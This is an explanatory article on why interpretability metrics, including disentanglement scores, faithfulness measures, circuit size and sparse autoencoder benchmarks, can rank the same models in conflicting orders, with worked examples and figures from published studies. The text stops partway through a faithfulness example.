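# When interpretability metrics disagree about which model is more interpretable

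## What does it mean to say that one model is more interpretable than another?

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does, whereas ordinary testing looks only at its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it in roughly this way. The word also names a property that some models seem to have more of than others. Most of these models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the activations it receives, and training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Nobody chooses what a given unit will respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards. They have devised many ways to score how easy that is, and the scores do not always rank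 models in the same order.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned DeiT-III, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, by setting 70% of its weights to zero in one version and 90% in another. Zhang then trained the remaining weights a little further to recover accuracy. One metric, modularity, splits the network's units into groups and measures how far the strong connections stay inside the groups, compared with shuffled copies of the same network. The original "dense" model scores 0.27, and the pruned ones score 0.54 and 1.03. Another metric counts how many internal components, or nodes, are enough to reproduce the model's decision about one category, such as American alligator. The dense model needs 15.0% of its nodes on average, and the pruned models need 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. That difference is small, but over 100 categories every 95% interval excludes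 zero. This is a ranking reversal, in which two metrics rank the same models in opposite orders, because the pruned models are more interpretable by modularity but less interpretable by node count.

### Units, decompositions and explanations

Zhang's modularity score describes the network's weights themselves, while the node count describes an explanation of a particular decision. An interpretability score may describe a model's own parts, a decomposition that researchers compute from the model, or an explanation of one output or behaviour.

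*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes an early method for scoring a model's own units. The method, Network Dissection, uses images in which people have labelled regions with 1,197 concepts, from colours to kinds of scene. For each unit, it marks the image regions where the unit's activation is in the top 0.5% and compares them with the regions labelled for each concept. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if the overlap, divided by the combined area, exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. Zhou and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, even though a network that undoes the rotation at the next step gives exactly the same outputs as before.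 Two models can therefore behave identically and differ greatly in how interpretable their units are.

Units in language models are often polysemantic: each responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to unmix them. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. In the notation of Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, it takes the list of activations x and computes a list z that is usually much longer,

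z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

and then tries to rebuild the original from it,

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the vectors b, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many non-zero entries. Each entry of z is a latent. An active latent adds a fixed pattern (its column of W_dec) to the reconstruction, in proportion to its strength. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept. One of the SAEs that Chanin tested represents the activations of a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using about 65,000 latents.

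An explanation of a single output is often an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic model that predicts meningitis, where an attribution might give high numbers to "fever" and "stiff neck". A circuit, by contrast, is a subset of the model's internal components said to carry out a particular task. Researchers check it by ablation, which means removing or replacing components to see what changes. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and gave it the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The model assigned a probability of 0.98 to "eat", and they found a circuit of 11 neurons for this prediction. The model kept 95% of that probability when they set every neuron outside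 the circuit to zero, and 20% when they set only those 11 to zero.

### The main families of metric

Disentanglement metrics measure how cleanly a model represents different factors of the data in different internal dimensions, and Network Dissection is closely related. Faithfulness metrics measure how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, usually by ablating the parts that the explanation ranks as important. Human tests measure whether people can use an explanation. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new images would activate it more strongly. Automated interpretability scores replace the person with a language model. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the passages on which a neuron was most active and write a description.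 GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into those where the neuron was active and those where it was inactive. The score is the share it sorted correctly, and guessing gives 0.5.

### From a score to a claim about a model

Researchers combine scores for a model's units into a score for the whole model with a simple summary, such as a count or an average. The choice of summary can change which model ranks first. Zhou and colleagues ranked five architectures by the number of concepts detected in the last convolutional layer: ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet. When they divided by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first. They preferred the plain count because it better reflects the diversity of concepts.

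A model can also be decomposed in many ways, and each decomposition can give a different score, so no single one of these scores is the model's interpretability. *DUNE* (2026) gives automated scores for a single layer of Gemma 3 270M. The layer's own units score 63.4, while three published SAEs for it, labelled small, medium and large, score 80.2, 76.3 and 73.3. The SAEs with higher scores reconstruct the layer less accurately (R² of 80.6, 85.2 and 88.7 for small, medium and large). Comparing two models through their SAEs therefore requires the same type of SAE for both, with the same number of latents and similar sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Even then, a gap in scores could mean that the method suits one model better.

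To compare models by their explanations, researchers usually average over many inputs or tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one to a set standard. Circuits in a model trained with mostly zero weights were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss (its average error at predicting text). They concluded from this that sparse weights make a model more interpretable, but noted that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability".

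Averaging does not help if the scale differs between models. Edin and colleagues show this with a toy example in which two models each take four inputs that can be present or absent. The OR model outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. The AND model adds the same amounts only if both inputs in a pair are present. With all four inputs present, both models output 1. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both computed by removing the inputs one by one, recording how far the output has fallen from 1 after each removal, and averaging the four falls. Comprehensiveness removes the most important inputs first, so a high average is good, while sufficiency removes the least important first, so a low average is good.

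In the AND model, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.7, removing x₃ as well brings the total drop to 1, and further removals have no effect. The best possible comprehensiveness is (0.7 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.925. In the OR model, removing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is still there, and the best order gives (0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 1)/4 = 0.6, so the AND model scores better. The ranking reverses for sufficiency, where lower is better: the best orders give (0.3 + 0.3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.65 for the AND model and (0 + 0 + 0.3 + 1)/4 = 0.325 for the OR model. Each score uses the best possible ordering of the inputs for that model and metric, so the gaps reflect only how the models combine their inputs. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared models on raw scores of this kind.

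A fair comparison has to hold several other things fixed:

- **Capability and size.** The story model of Korznikov and colleagues, which lets only eight neurons per layer fire at a time, has an automated score of 0.866. They compared it with a dense model of equal loss (0.605) and with a dense model of equal width (0.667). Without the second comparison, the extra width might have explained the result.
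- **Training history.** Zhang gave a copy of the dense model the extra training without the pruning. That alone enlarged its circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58.
- **Accuracy of the explanation.** A circuit can be small because it reproduces the model badly. Zhang therefore trimmed all circuits for a category to the same level of agreement with their models before counting nodes.
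- **The inputs sampled.** *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets neurons against the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. On the inputs that activate them most, the two score about the same. Across the full range of activations the neurons fall behind.
- **The settings of the method.** Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers had tuned the standard procedure for synthesising images that activate a unit mainly on one network, GoogLeNet. They had to adjust it separately for each unit to avoid favouring that model.

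The text used for testing matters too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write rules for when a single weight affects the output. They applied this to a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training stories. When the rules were tested on the same text used to write them, 21.4% of the sparse model's non-zero weights passed, compared with 13.2% of the dense model's. Under a stricter test on ten fresh samples of text, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. The sparse model scored higher both times, but its advantage grew from a factor of 1.6 to more than 6.

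### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a construct is a property that a metric is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as interpretability or faithfulness. An operationalization is a procedure that turns the construct into a number. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) operationalizes interpretability as the number of non-zero coefficients for linear models and the number of nodes for decision trees. It compares models only within each family, because a coefficient and a tree node don't take a reader the same effort to understand. The construct itself can also leave open what counts as a single meaning. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) notes that a unit that responds to both cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species.

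A metric's reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when a measurement is repeated, and its validity is the degree to which it measures the construct people use it for. A metric can be reliable without being valid, and Chanin found an example in a standard set of SAE tests. Targeted Probe Perturbation deletes the latents most closely tied to one category and checks whether this harms detection of that category more than detection of others. In the version that deletes 500 latents, five runs on the same SAE gave a mean of 0.345 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the score is fairly repeatable. But the score falls as an SAE is trained, so taken at face value it would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one.

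### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Rank correlation measures the agreement between two metrics' rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). For example, metric A could rank the five architectures from Network Dissection by their published counts of detected concepts. A hypothetical metric B could put VGG first, as the share of units did, and leave the other four in the same order as in metric A.

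| Model | Rank on A | Rank on B | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| DenseNet | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| VGG | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models and squared rank differences that add up to 6, rho = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Kendall's tau compares how the metrics order each pair of models. They agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two (VGG with ResNet, VGG with DenseNet), so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

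Both values look respectable, although the metrics disagree about which model is best. Five models is also a very small sample. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 14 give a rho of 0.7 or more against any fixed order, so a random ranking would reach that level about one time in nine.

Measured correlations vary widely. Chanin found that the average rho between pairs of metrics was 0.44 across SAEs of very different designs, but 0.08 among close variants of one design. Edin and colleagues rescaled raw sufficiency scores to the range possible for each model. On long Yelp reviews, tau between the raw and rescaled rankings was 0.97 for attribution methods and 0.47 for models. Raw scores were thus a decent guide to which method to use on a given model, but they were poor at identifying which model had the more faithful explanations.

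### Several aims under one word

An older reason to expect disagreement comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which argued that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept". Lipton observed that people ask for it when accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about, which differs from case to case. They may want grounds for trust, hypotheses about causes, assurance that a model will work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. In one of his examples, a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have removed the aggressive treatment that lowered their risk.

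Lipton also distinguished several properties that people call interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably reaches a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations, such as attributions or verbal justifications, may be useful without showing how the model works. Whether the familiar claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true therefore depends on which property is meant. Linear models have greater algorithmic transparency, but they are not simulatable when they have thousands of inputs, or decomposable when those inputs are heavily engineered, whereas deep networks usually work on raw data whose features a person can recognise. Lipton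 concluded that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition.

His argument rests on a reading of the literature rather than on measurements, but it fits Zhang's result well. Modularity concerns whether a model can be divided into parts, and node count concerns how much a person must follow to understand one decision, so there is no strong reason to expect the two to rise and fall together. The toy models of Edin and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both meant to measure faithfulness, yet they rank different models higher, so a difference of aims cannot explain every reversal.

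## Do disentanglement scores agree on which representation is best?

Disentanglement is easier to check than most kinds of interpretability because researchers can use a program to generate test images from a few known settings, called factors of variation. In dSprites, a widely used set, each image shows one white shape on a black background, and the factors are its shape, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Shapes3D shows a coloured object in a room and has six factors, including the object's size, the colour of the wall and the viewing angle. A network without access to the factors then compresses each image into a representation, which is a short list of numbers called codes. The representation is disentangled, roughly, if separate codes encode separate factors.

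Which representation is best depends on the list of factors it is compared with. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives the example of a set of rectangles. Length and width describe every rectangle, but so do diagonal and width. A code for the diagonal matches one factor on the second list but mixes two on the first. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that independent factors can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the images, so the images alone can't show which list to use. Disentanglement scores therefore compare the codes with a list that researchers supply.

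### What the scores compute

Most scores start from a table with a row for each code and a column for each factor. Each entry is often the mutual information between the code and the factor, I(c; f) = H(f) − H(f | c). The entropy H(f) is the uncertainty about the factor's value in bits, and H(f | c) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the code. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, so a code that determines the result carries 1 bit of information about it.

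The mutual information gap (MIG) takes each factor in turn and finds the two codes that carry most information about it. With K factors,

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(c₍₁₎; fₖ) − I(c₍₂₎; fₖ)] / H(fₖ),

where c₍₁₎ and c₍₂₎ are the best and second-best codes for factor fₖ. The score is 1 if one code carries all of each factor and no other code carries any of it.

Modularity goes through the codes instead of the factors. If m_ij is the mutual information between code i and factor j, and θᵢ is the largest entry in row i, then

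δᵢ = Σⱼ m_ij² / (θᵢ² (K − 1)),

where the sum leaves out the largest entry. Modularity is the plain average of 1 − δᵢ over the codes, so it is 1 if each code is informative about a single factor.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which are separate scores. A researcher trains a predictor of each factor from all the codes together and records R_ij, the importance of code i in predicting factor j. Dividing row i by its total gives a set of shares pᵢ, and

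Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log K.

Dᵢ is 1 if code i matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. DCI disentanglement is the average of Dᵢ over the codes, weighted by each code's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, with the number of codes in place of K, and is 1 if each factor depends on a single code. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions, regardless of which codes they rely on.

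The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) resembles MIG, but it measures how well each code predicts a factor on its own, using a linear model, and takes the gap between the best two. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores share their names with two training methods, and they need the program that draws the images. For the BetaVAE score, a researcher draws pairs of images that have one factor in common and differ at random in the rest, averages the differences between their codes, and trains a linear classifier to identify the shared factor. For the FactorVAE score, the researcher draws a batch with one factor fixed, finds the code that varies least compared with its usual variation, and guesses the factor from which code that is. Both scores are the accuracy of the guesses. (RAVEL, a later benchmark used on sparse autoencoders, applies a related idea to facts in language models.)

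### Two clean copies or one mixed code

Suppose the data have two independent factors, each a fair coin toss with an entropy of 1 bit. Model A has four codes, which hold two full copies of each factor. Model B has two codes, and each carries 0.9 bits about its own factor and 0.3 bits about the other. (A code in B can carry 1.2 bits in all because it takes more than two values.)

In model A, the best two codes for each factor both carry 1 bit about it, so MIG is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. In model B, they carry 0.9 and 0.3 bits, so MIG is (0.9 − 0.3)/1 = 0.6. For modularity, every code in A has δ = 0²/(1² × 1) = 0 and scores 1, while every code in B has δ = 0.3²/(0.9² × 1) = 0.09/0.81 ≈ 0.11 and scores about 0.89. B therefore has the higher MIG but the lower modularity. Noise did not cause this reversal, because both scores are computed from the same table of exact values.

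We can also apply the DCI formulas to that table, using mutual information as the measure of importance. Each code in A matters for only one factor, so disentanglement is 1. In B, each code's importance is split 0.75 to 0.25 between the two factors. The entropy of that split is 0.81 bits, so disentanglement is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Completeness is 0.5 for A, where each factor is spread evenly over two of the four codes, and 0.19 for B.

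| Score | Model A (duplicates) | Model B (mixtures) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0 | 0.60 | B |
| Modularity | 1 | 0.89 | A |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.19 | A |
| DCI completeness | 0.50 | 0.19 | A |

Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe a representation of rectangles much like model A, with codes x, x², y and y³ for length x and width y. Each code depends on only one side, but changing either side alters two codes. Researchers have used "disentangled" to mean that each code captures one factor, and also to mean that each factor is captured by one code, which is called compactness. MIG and SAP measure compactness, while modularity, DCI disentanglement, BetaVAE and FactorVAE are meant to measure whether each code captures one factor.

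Which of the two matters depends on the use. Model A is better for reading off what a code stands for. But deleting one code to erase a factor would fail completely in A, because the other copy survives. In B, the deletion would remove most of the factor, though it would also damage the other factor somewhat.

The difference in aims doesn't explain all the rankings in the table. Completeness also measures compactness, yet it ranks A first. It compares a factor's spread with an even spread over every available code, so a factor spread evenly over two of four codes gets half the maximum score. MIG measures only the gap between the top two codes, which is zero when one is a perfect copy of the other.

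### Agreement across 12,000 trained models

To measure how often such reversals occur beyond a contrived pair of models, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress an image into a few codes (here, ten) and rebuild it from them. They used six training methods, each with its own penalty to encourage disentangled codes. On each of seven data sets, they trained every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. They then computed six disentanglement scores for the models and the Spearman correlations between the scores.

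All the scores except modularity were positively correlated. The correlations were strong on dSprites and two variants, one with coloured shapes and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as background. They were mild on the other four datasets, including a version of dSprites with noisy backgrounds. The two pairs that agreed best were BetaVAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement.

The first pair's agreement is expected, because the two procedures are nearly the same. The agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising, because MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement does not. It is equally surprising that modularity disagrees with DCI disentanglement, because the two have the same aim.

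One likely reason modularity disagrees with the other scores is that its formula gives every code equal weight. With ten codes and five factors, as in dSprites, several codes may be idle, meaning they encode no factor, but their estimated mutual information with the factors is rarely exactly zero. Suppose model A gained two idle codes that each appear to carry 0.01 bits about both factors. Each idle code has δ = 1 and scores 0, so modularity falls from 1 to 4/6 = 0.67. DCI disentanglement only falls to 0.99, because the idle codes account for 1% of the total importance, and MIG doesn't change.

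Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets. They also took two models trained on Shapes3D, varied one code at a time, and inspected the resulting images. The two models looked about equally disentangled, though the second was arguably a little better. The first had the higher MIG, 0.66 against 0.33, but the lower DCI disentanglement, 0.77 against 0.94. These two scores agree with each other better than any other pair across thousands of models, but they can still rank two models in opposite orders by a wide margin.

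*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), a smaller comparison, also found several disagreements when it applied five kinds of score to models of Shapes3D. On dSprites, β-VAE led on DCI disentanglement (0.305) and completeness (0.365), but an ordinary variational autoencoder came much closer to it on informativeness. The β-VAE penalty seems mainly to rearrange information among the codes rather than extract more of it. The Shapes3D results rest on only three random seeds per model, which is few given that the seed accounted for 41% of the variance in scores in the larger study. Training method and penalty strength together explained the other 59%.

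### The table behind the score

The 2020 study also explained why MIG and DCI disentanglement agree so well despite their different aims. Each score first estimates a table of codes and factors and then summarises it, and the scores differ in both steps. To estimate the table, MIG and modularity sort each code's values into 20 bins and compute mutual information from 10,000 images. DCI uses importances from a predictor built from many small decision trees. SAP uses the accuracy of a linear classifier given one code at a time.

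Locatello and colleagues separated the steps by applying every summary to every table. With the table held fixed, MIG, SAP and completeness agreed closely, and DCI disentanglement agreed less well with MIG and SAP, as expected from their definitions. The published versions of the scores did not show this pattern, largely because SAP's classifier produces many medium-sized entries where the other methods produce one or two large ones.

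They then held the summary fixed and changed the table. This generally changed the rankings of the models, by an amount that depended on the data set. The rankings changed less with the MIG and SAP summaries than with modularity and DCI disentanglement. The choice of table can also change which factors appear most entangled in a single model. For the model with the best DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D, these were object colour and object size according to tree importances, but azimuth and wall colour according to mutual information.

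Scores sometimes disagree because they are computed with different predictors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) consider data in which one factor is the cube of another, and a perfect representation with one code per factor. A tree-based predictor can predict either factor from either code, so it spreads importance across both codes and DCI disentanglement drops below 1. A linear predictor needs the matching code for each factor, so the score stays at 1.

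A different estimator does not always mean a different order. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) estimated mutual information in two ways, with a trained neural network and with distances between neighbouring data points. The values differed, but the ranking of the methods stayed consistent. (Its "MIG" is also a different quantity from the one above: it compares the information that two parts of a representation carry about a single label.)

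The scores disagree mainly because they compute different things, not because of random error. Each score is fairly reliable given enough labelled data. When Locatello and colleagues computed each score twice with 10,000 images, the two rankings were similar, although with 100 images they were much less stable.

### Mixed codes with high scores

A score can also fail to measure its intended property. Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested whether five scores are high for representations that have the intended property and low for those that lack it. They found counterexamples for every score except MIG.

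For FactorVAE, they built three codes that are all weighted sums of the same three factors:

c₁ = 0.5f₁ + 0.4f₂ + 0.5f₃
c₂ = 0.4f₁ + 0.5f₂ + 0.5f₃
c₃ = 0.4f₁ + 0.4f₂ + 0.6f₃

Every code depends heavily on every factor, but the FactorVAE score is a perfect 1. Fixing f₁ leaves c₁ with 62% of its usual variance and the other two codes with about 76%, so c₁ varies least. Likewise, c₂ varies least when f₂ is fixed, and c₃ when f₃ is fixed. The fixed factor is guessed only from which code varies least, not by how much, so the guess is always right. The BetaVAE score has a similar weakness. It is still 0.997 in their example, where each code copies one of two factors, chosen at random for every image.

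DCI disentanglement can be too low for a good representation and too high for a flawed one. Suppose there are eleven factors and eleven codes, and each code has 80% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of the other ten. This representation is close to ideal, but the small shares add up in the entropy and the score is only 0.6. Modularity squares the small entries before adding them, so a code whose mutual information with the factors had the same proportions would score 0.999. In another example, one of two codes carries its factor cleanly, while the second carries very little information and mixes factors. Weighting by importance nearly removes the second code from the average, so DCI disentanglement is 0.957.

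SAP fails because it measures only linear relationships between factors and codes. If each code is the fifteenth power of its own factor, the codes separate the factors perfectly, but SAP is only 0.32. SAP can also be too high. It is 0.98 when a third code, f₁²⁵ + f₂²⁵, is added to two codes that each depend on one factor, even though each factor then affects two codes.

MIG meets both requirements, but only as a measure of compactness. Its score of 0 for model A is correct by that standard, however easy the model's codes are to read. Sepliarskaia and colleagues proposed their own score, 3CharM, which uses the cleanest code for each factor and ignores any extra copies. It scores model A at 1 and model B at 0.6.

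These cases are hand-made, and trained networks may rarely produce anything like them. Sepliarskaia and colleagues found that all the scores, including the new one, were strongly correlated on dSprites and Cars3D, a set of car images.

### Factors that vary together

In most of these test sets, every combination of factors is equally common, which is unrealistic. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, and a network trained on photographs of people might reasonably learn one code for overall size. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to study such correlations. They sampled images so that two factors, such as object size and azimuth in Shapes3D, rose and fell together, then measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the codes.

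| Correlation in Shapes3D | Entanglement of size and azimuth | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weakest | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was in the same direction but smaller on dSprites (0.17 against 0.13 at the strongest correlation) and on MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm (0.20 against 0.16). The theoretical explanation is that a model that assumes independent codes can match the distribution of correlated data exactly only if its codes mix the factors, so ordinary training favours codes that mix them.

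Of the 180 models trained with the strongest correlation in Shapes3D, the one with the highest DCI score still mixed size and azimuth across two codes. Träuble and colleagues concluded that standard scores over all the factors are not enough to reveal this mixing. Six factors make fifteen pairs, so one badly mixed pair has little effect on an overall score. That pair could still matter a great deal if one of its factors were a protected attribute such as sex. Träuble and colleagues also found that predictions from these codes became less fair as the correlation grew.

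When the data used for scoring are also correlated, the scores themselves can be wrong. Joshi and colleagues studied this with constructed codes, which ruled out training as the cause of any failure. One of the main metrics they examined was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different code to maximize the average absolute correlation. They reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 in two neighbouring fields and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² (the share of each factor's variance that a predictor recovers from the codes) and two used DCI.

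One of their examples has three factors. The first code copies f₁, while the second and third are both f₂ + f₃, so nobody could recover f₂ or f₃ separately. If f₂ and f₃ have correlation ρ and equal variance, and f₁ is unrelated to them, then

MCC = (1/3)(1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2)).

This is 0.80 with ρ = 0 and 0.98 with ρ = 0.9, although only the data have changed, not the codes. DCI disentanglement has the opposite fault. It fell close to zero for linear mixtures of correlated factors, even though those codes preserved all the information. R² was unaffected by the correlation, but it can't replace the other two because it gives the same result for mixed and unmixed codes.

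The number of codes also affects the scores. If the sine and cosine of a factor are stored in two codes, both are needed to determine the factor. MCC, which allows one code per factor, is about 0.85 in this case and falls to about 0.65 when ten codes share each factor, while DCI disentanglement stays near 1. But when every code is a mixture of all the factors, DCI disentanglement rises from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though the codes are no less mixed. A comparison between representations of different lengths can therefore favour the longer one simply because it is longer.

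Some scores can also be high when a representation omits factors. MCC gives a perfect score to codes that capture one factor exactly and leave out all the others. Joshi and colleagues also prove that with enough data, DCI disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 for any clean but partial representation of independent factors. A factor that no code predicts has no weight in the average, so only informativeness would fall.

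### Metrics derived from a logical definition

Starting from an exact definition should help if the only problem is loosely designed formulas. In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) define modularity as the logical statement that there is a function for each code such that, for all combinations of factors, the code equals that function of its own factor alone. They then turn each part of the statement into a numerical operation. "Equals" becomes a distance, "and" becomes addition, "for all" becomes a maximum, a sum or an average, and "there is" becomes the smallest value any choice of function can achieve.

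In practice, this means fixing one factor, varying the others and measuring how much its code changes. Suppose the first factor is fixed at 0, and the first code takes the values 1 and 3 as the second factor varies. The best constant approximation is 2, and the error is the spread of the values around 2. Zhang and Sugiyama prove that the total error is zero exactly when the representation is modular. They use a separate metric for informativeness because a code that never changes is perfectly modular but carries no information.

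The proof does not cover imperfect representations, and there are several ways to measure the spread of a set of values. Zhang and Sugiyama built ten representations of three factors and scored them with five versions of the modularity metric, rescaled so that 1 is perfect. One representation rotates the factors into mixtures, and another stores extra copies of factors in the wrong places. The version based on the radius of the smallest enclosing sphere gives the rotation 0.22 and the copies 0.24. The version based on variance reverses the order, giving them 0.80 and 0.67.

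In the published scores for the six non-modular representations, the radius and variance versions agree on the order of nine of the fifteen pairs, disagree on three and tie on three, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 3)/15 = 0.4. The variance version and DCI disentanglement agree on two pairs, disagree on ten and tie on three, so tau is −0.53. Six constructed cases are too few to show how the metrics would rank trained networks, but they do show that metrics based on the same definition can rank representations differently.

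Much of the conflict with DCI arises because the logical definition assigns each factor to a particular place in the representation. When the three factors are stored perfectly but in the wrong order, the variance version gives 0.74, while MIG and all three DCI scores give 1. The order would not matter to a researcher who can relabel the codes afterwards, but a system that always reads colour from the first code would fail.

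### Whether positive correlation is enough

The scores mostly rise and fall together, except for modularity and, in the 2020 study, a score for robustness to interventions. Someone who trains these models might therefore think that any of the other scores is good enough for choosing a model.

Locatello and colleagues tested this fairly directly. For a given score, data set and random seed, they chose the training method and penalty strength that did best. They then trained a model with the same settings but a different seed, and checked whether it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model. It did so 81.9% of the time on the same score and data set, but 62.1% of the time on a different score and the same data set. Chance is about 50%, so changing the score removed more than half of the advantage over chance. When the data set changed as well, the figure fell to 52.7%.

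Those figures average over all the scores, including the ones that agree with hardly any others, so the loss would presumably be smaller between MIG and DCI disentanglement. But the Shapes3D models with MIG of 0.66 and 0.33 show that even these two scores can't be relied on to agree in a single comparison. Scores with a correlation usually called strong can still rank many pairs of models differently. These reversals are likely to be most common among models of similar quality, which researchers most need to tell apart. The weak agreement that Chanin found among close variants of one SAE design fits this pattern.

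The scores would be easier to defend, despite their differences, if they all predicted something useful. Locatello and colleagues tested how well simple classifiers could recover the factors from the codes. On the dSprites variants, and to some extent on Shapes3D, recovery was better for models with higher scores, whichever score was used, except modularity. On Cars3D the relationship was weak or absent. Where recovery was better, it was unclear whether disentanglement was responsible, because some of the scores may partly measure how much information the codes contain. Classifiers also did not reliably learn from fewer examples when models had higher scores, although this expected benefit had been one of the main arguments for disentangled representations.

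Positive correlation between disentanglement scores is enough to discard clearly poor settings on data like dSprites, but a claim that one good model is more disentangled than another also needs to specify the property, the list of factors and how the table was estimated.

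## Do faithfulness metrics agree on which explanation is accurate?

Disentanglement scores compare a network's codes with a list of known factors. Attributions usually can't be checked this way, because no one knows how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input and checking whether the explanation fits how the model's output responds. There are many versions of this test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves with a small example that a different explanation of the same prediction can score best under each of three widely used versions.

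### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let s(x) be the score that a model gives to its predicted class for an input x, such as the probability of meningitis for a patient's record. An attribution φ gives each feature i a number φᵢ. A rationale R is a set of features that the explanation selects, often the few with the highest attributions.

Infidelity treats the attribution as a forecast. A researcher subtracts a random change I from the input, and the attribution predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, which is each feature's attribution times the change in that feature, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of the forecast, so lower is better:

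infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

The other two metrics need only a rationale:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)
comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

As before, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good, because a faithful rationale should support the prediction on its own, and the prediction should weaken without it. Edin and colleagues averaged both metrics over a series of removals, whereas the basic versions here use a single set of features.

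### Four features and three winners

In the example, a model takes four features, each present or absent, and scores 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12, to 8. Removing feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, to 17, 18 or 19. With only two features present, the scores are 1 for {1, 2}, 7 for {2, 3}, 6 for {3, 4} and 5 for {1, 4}.

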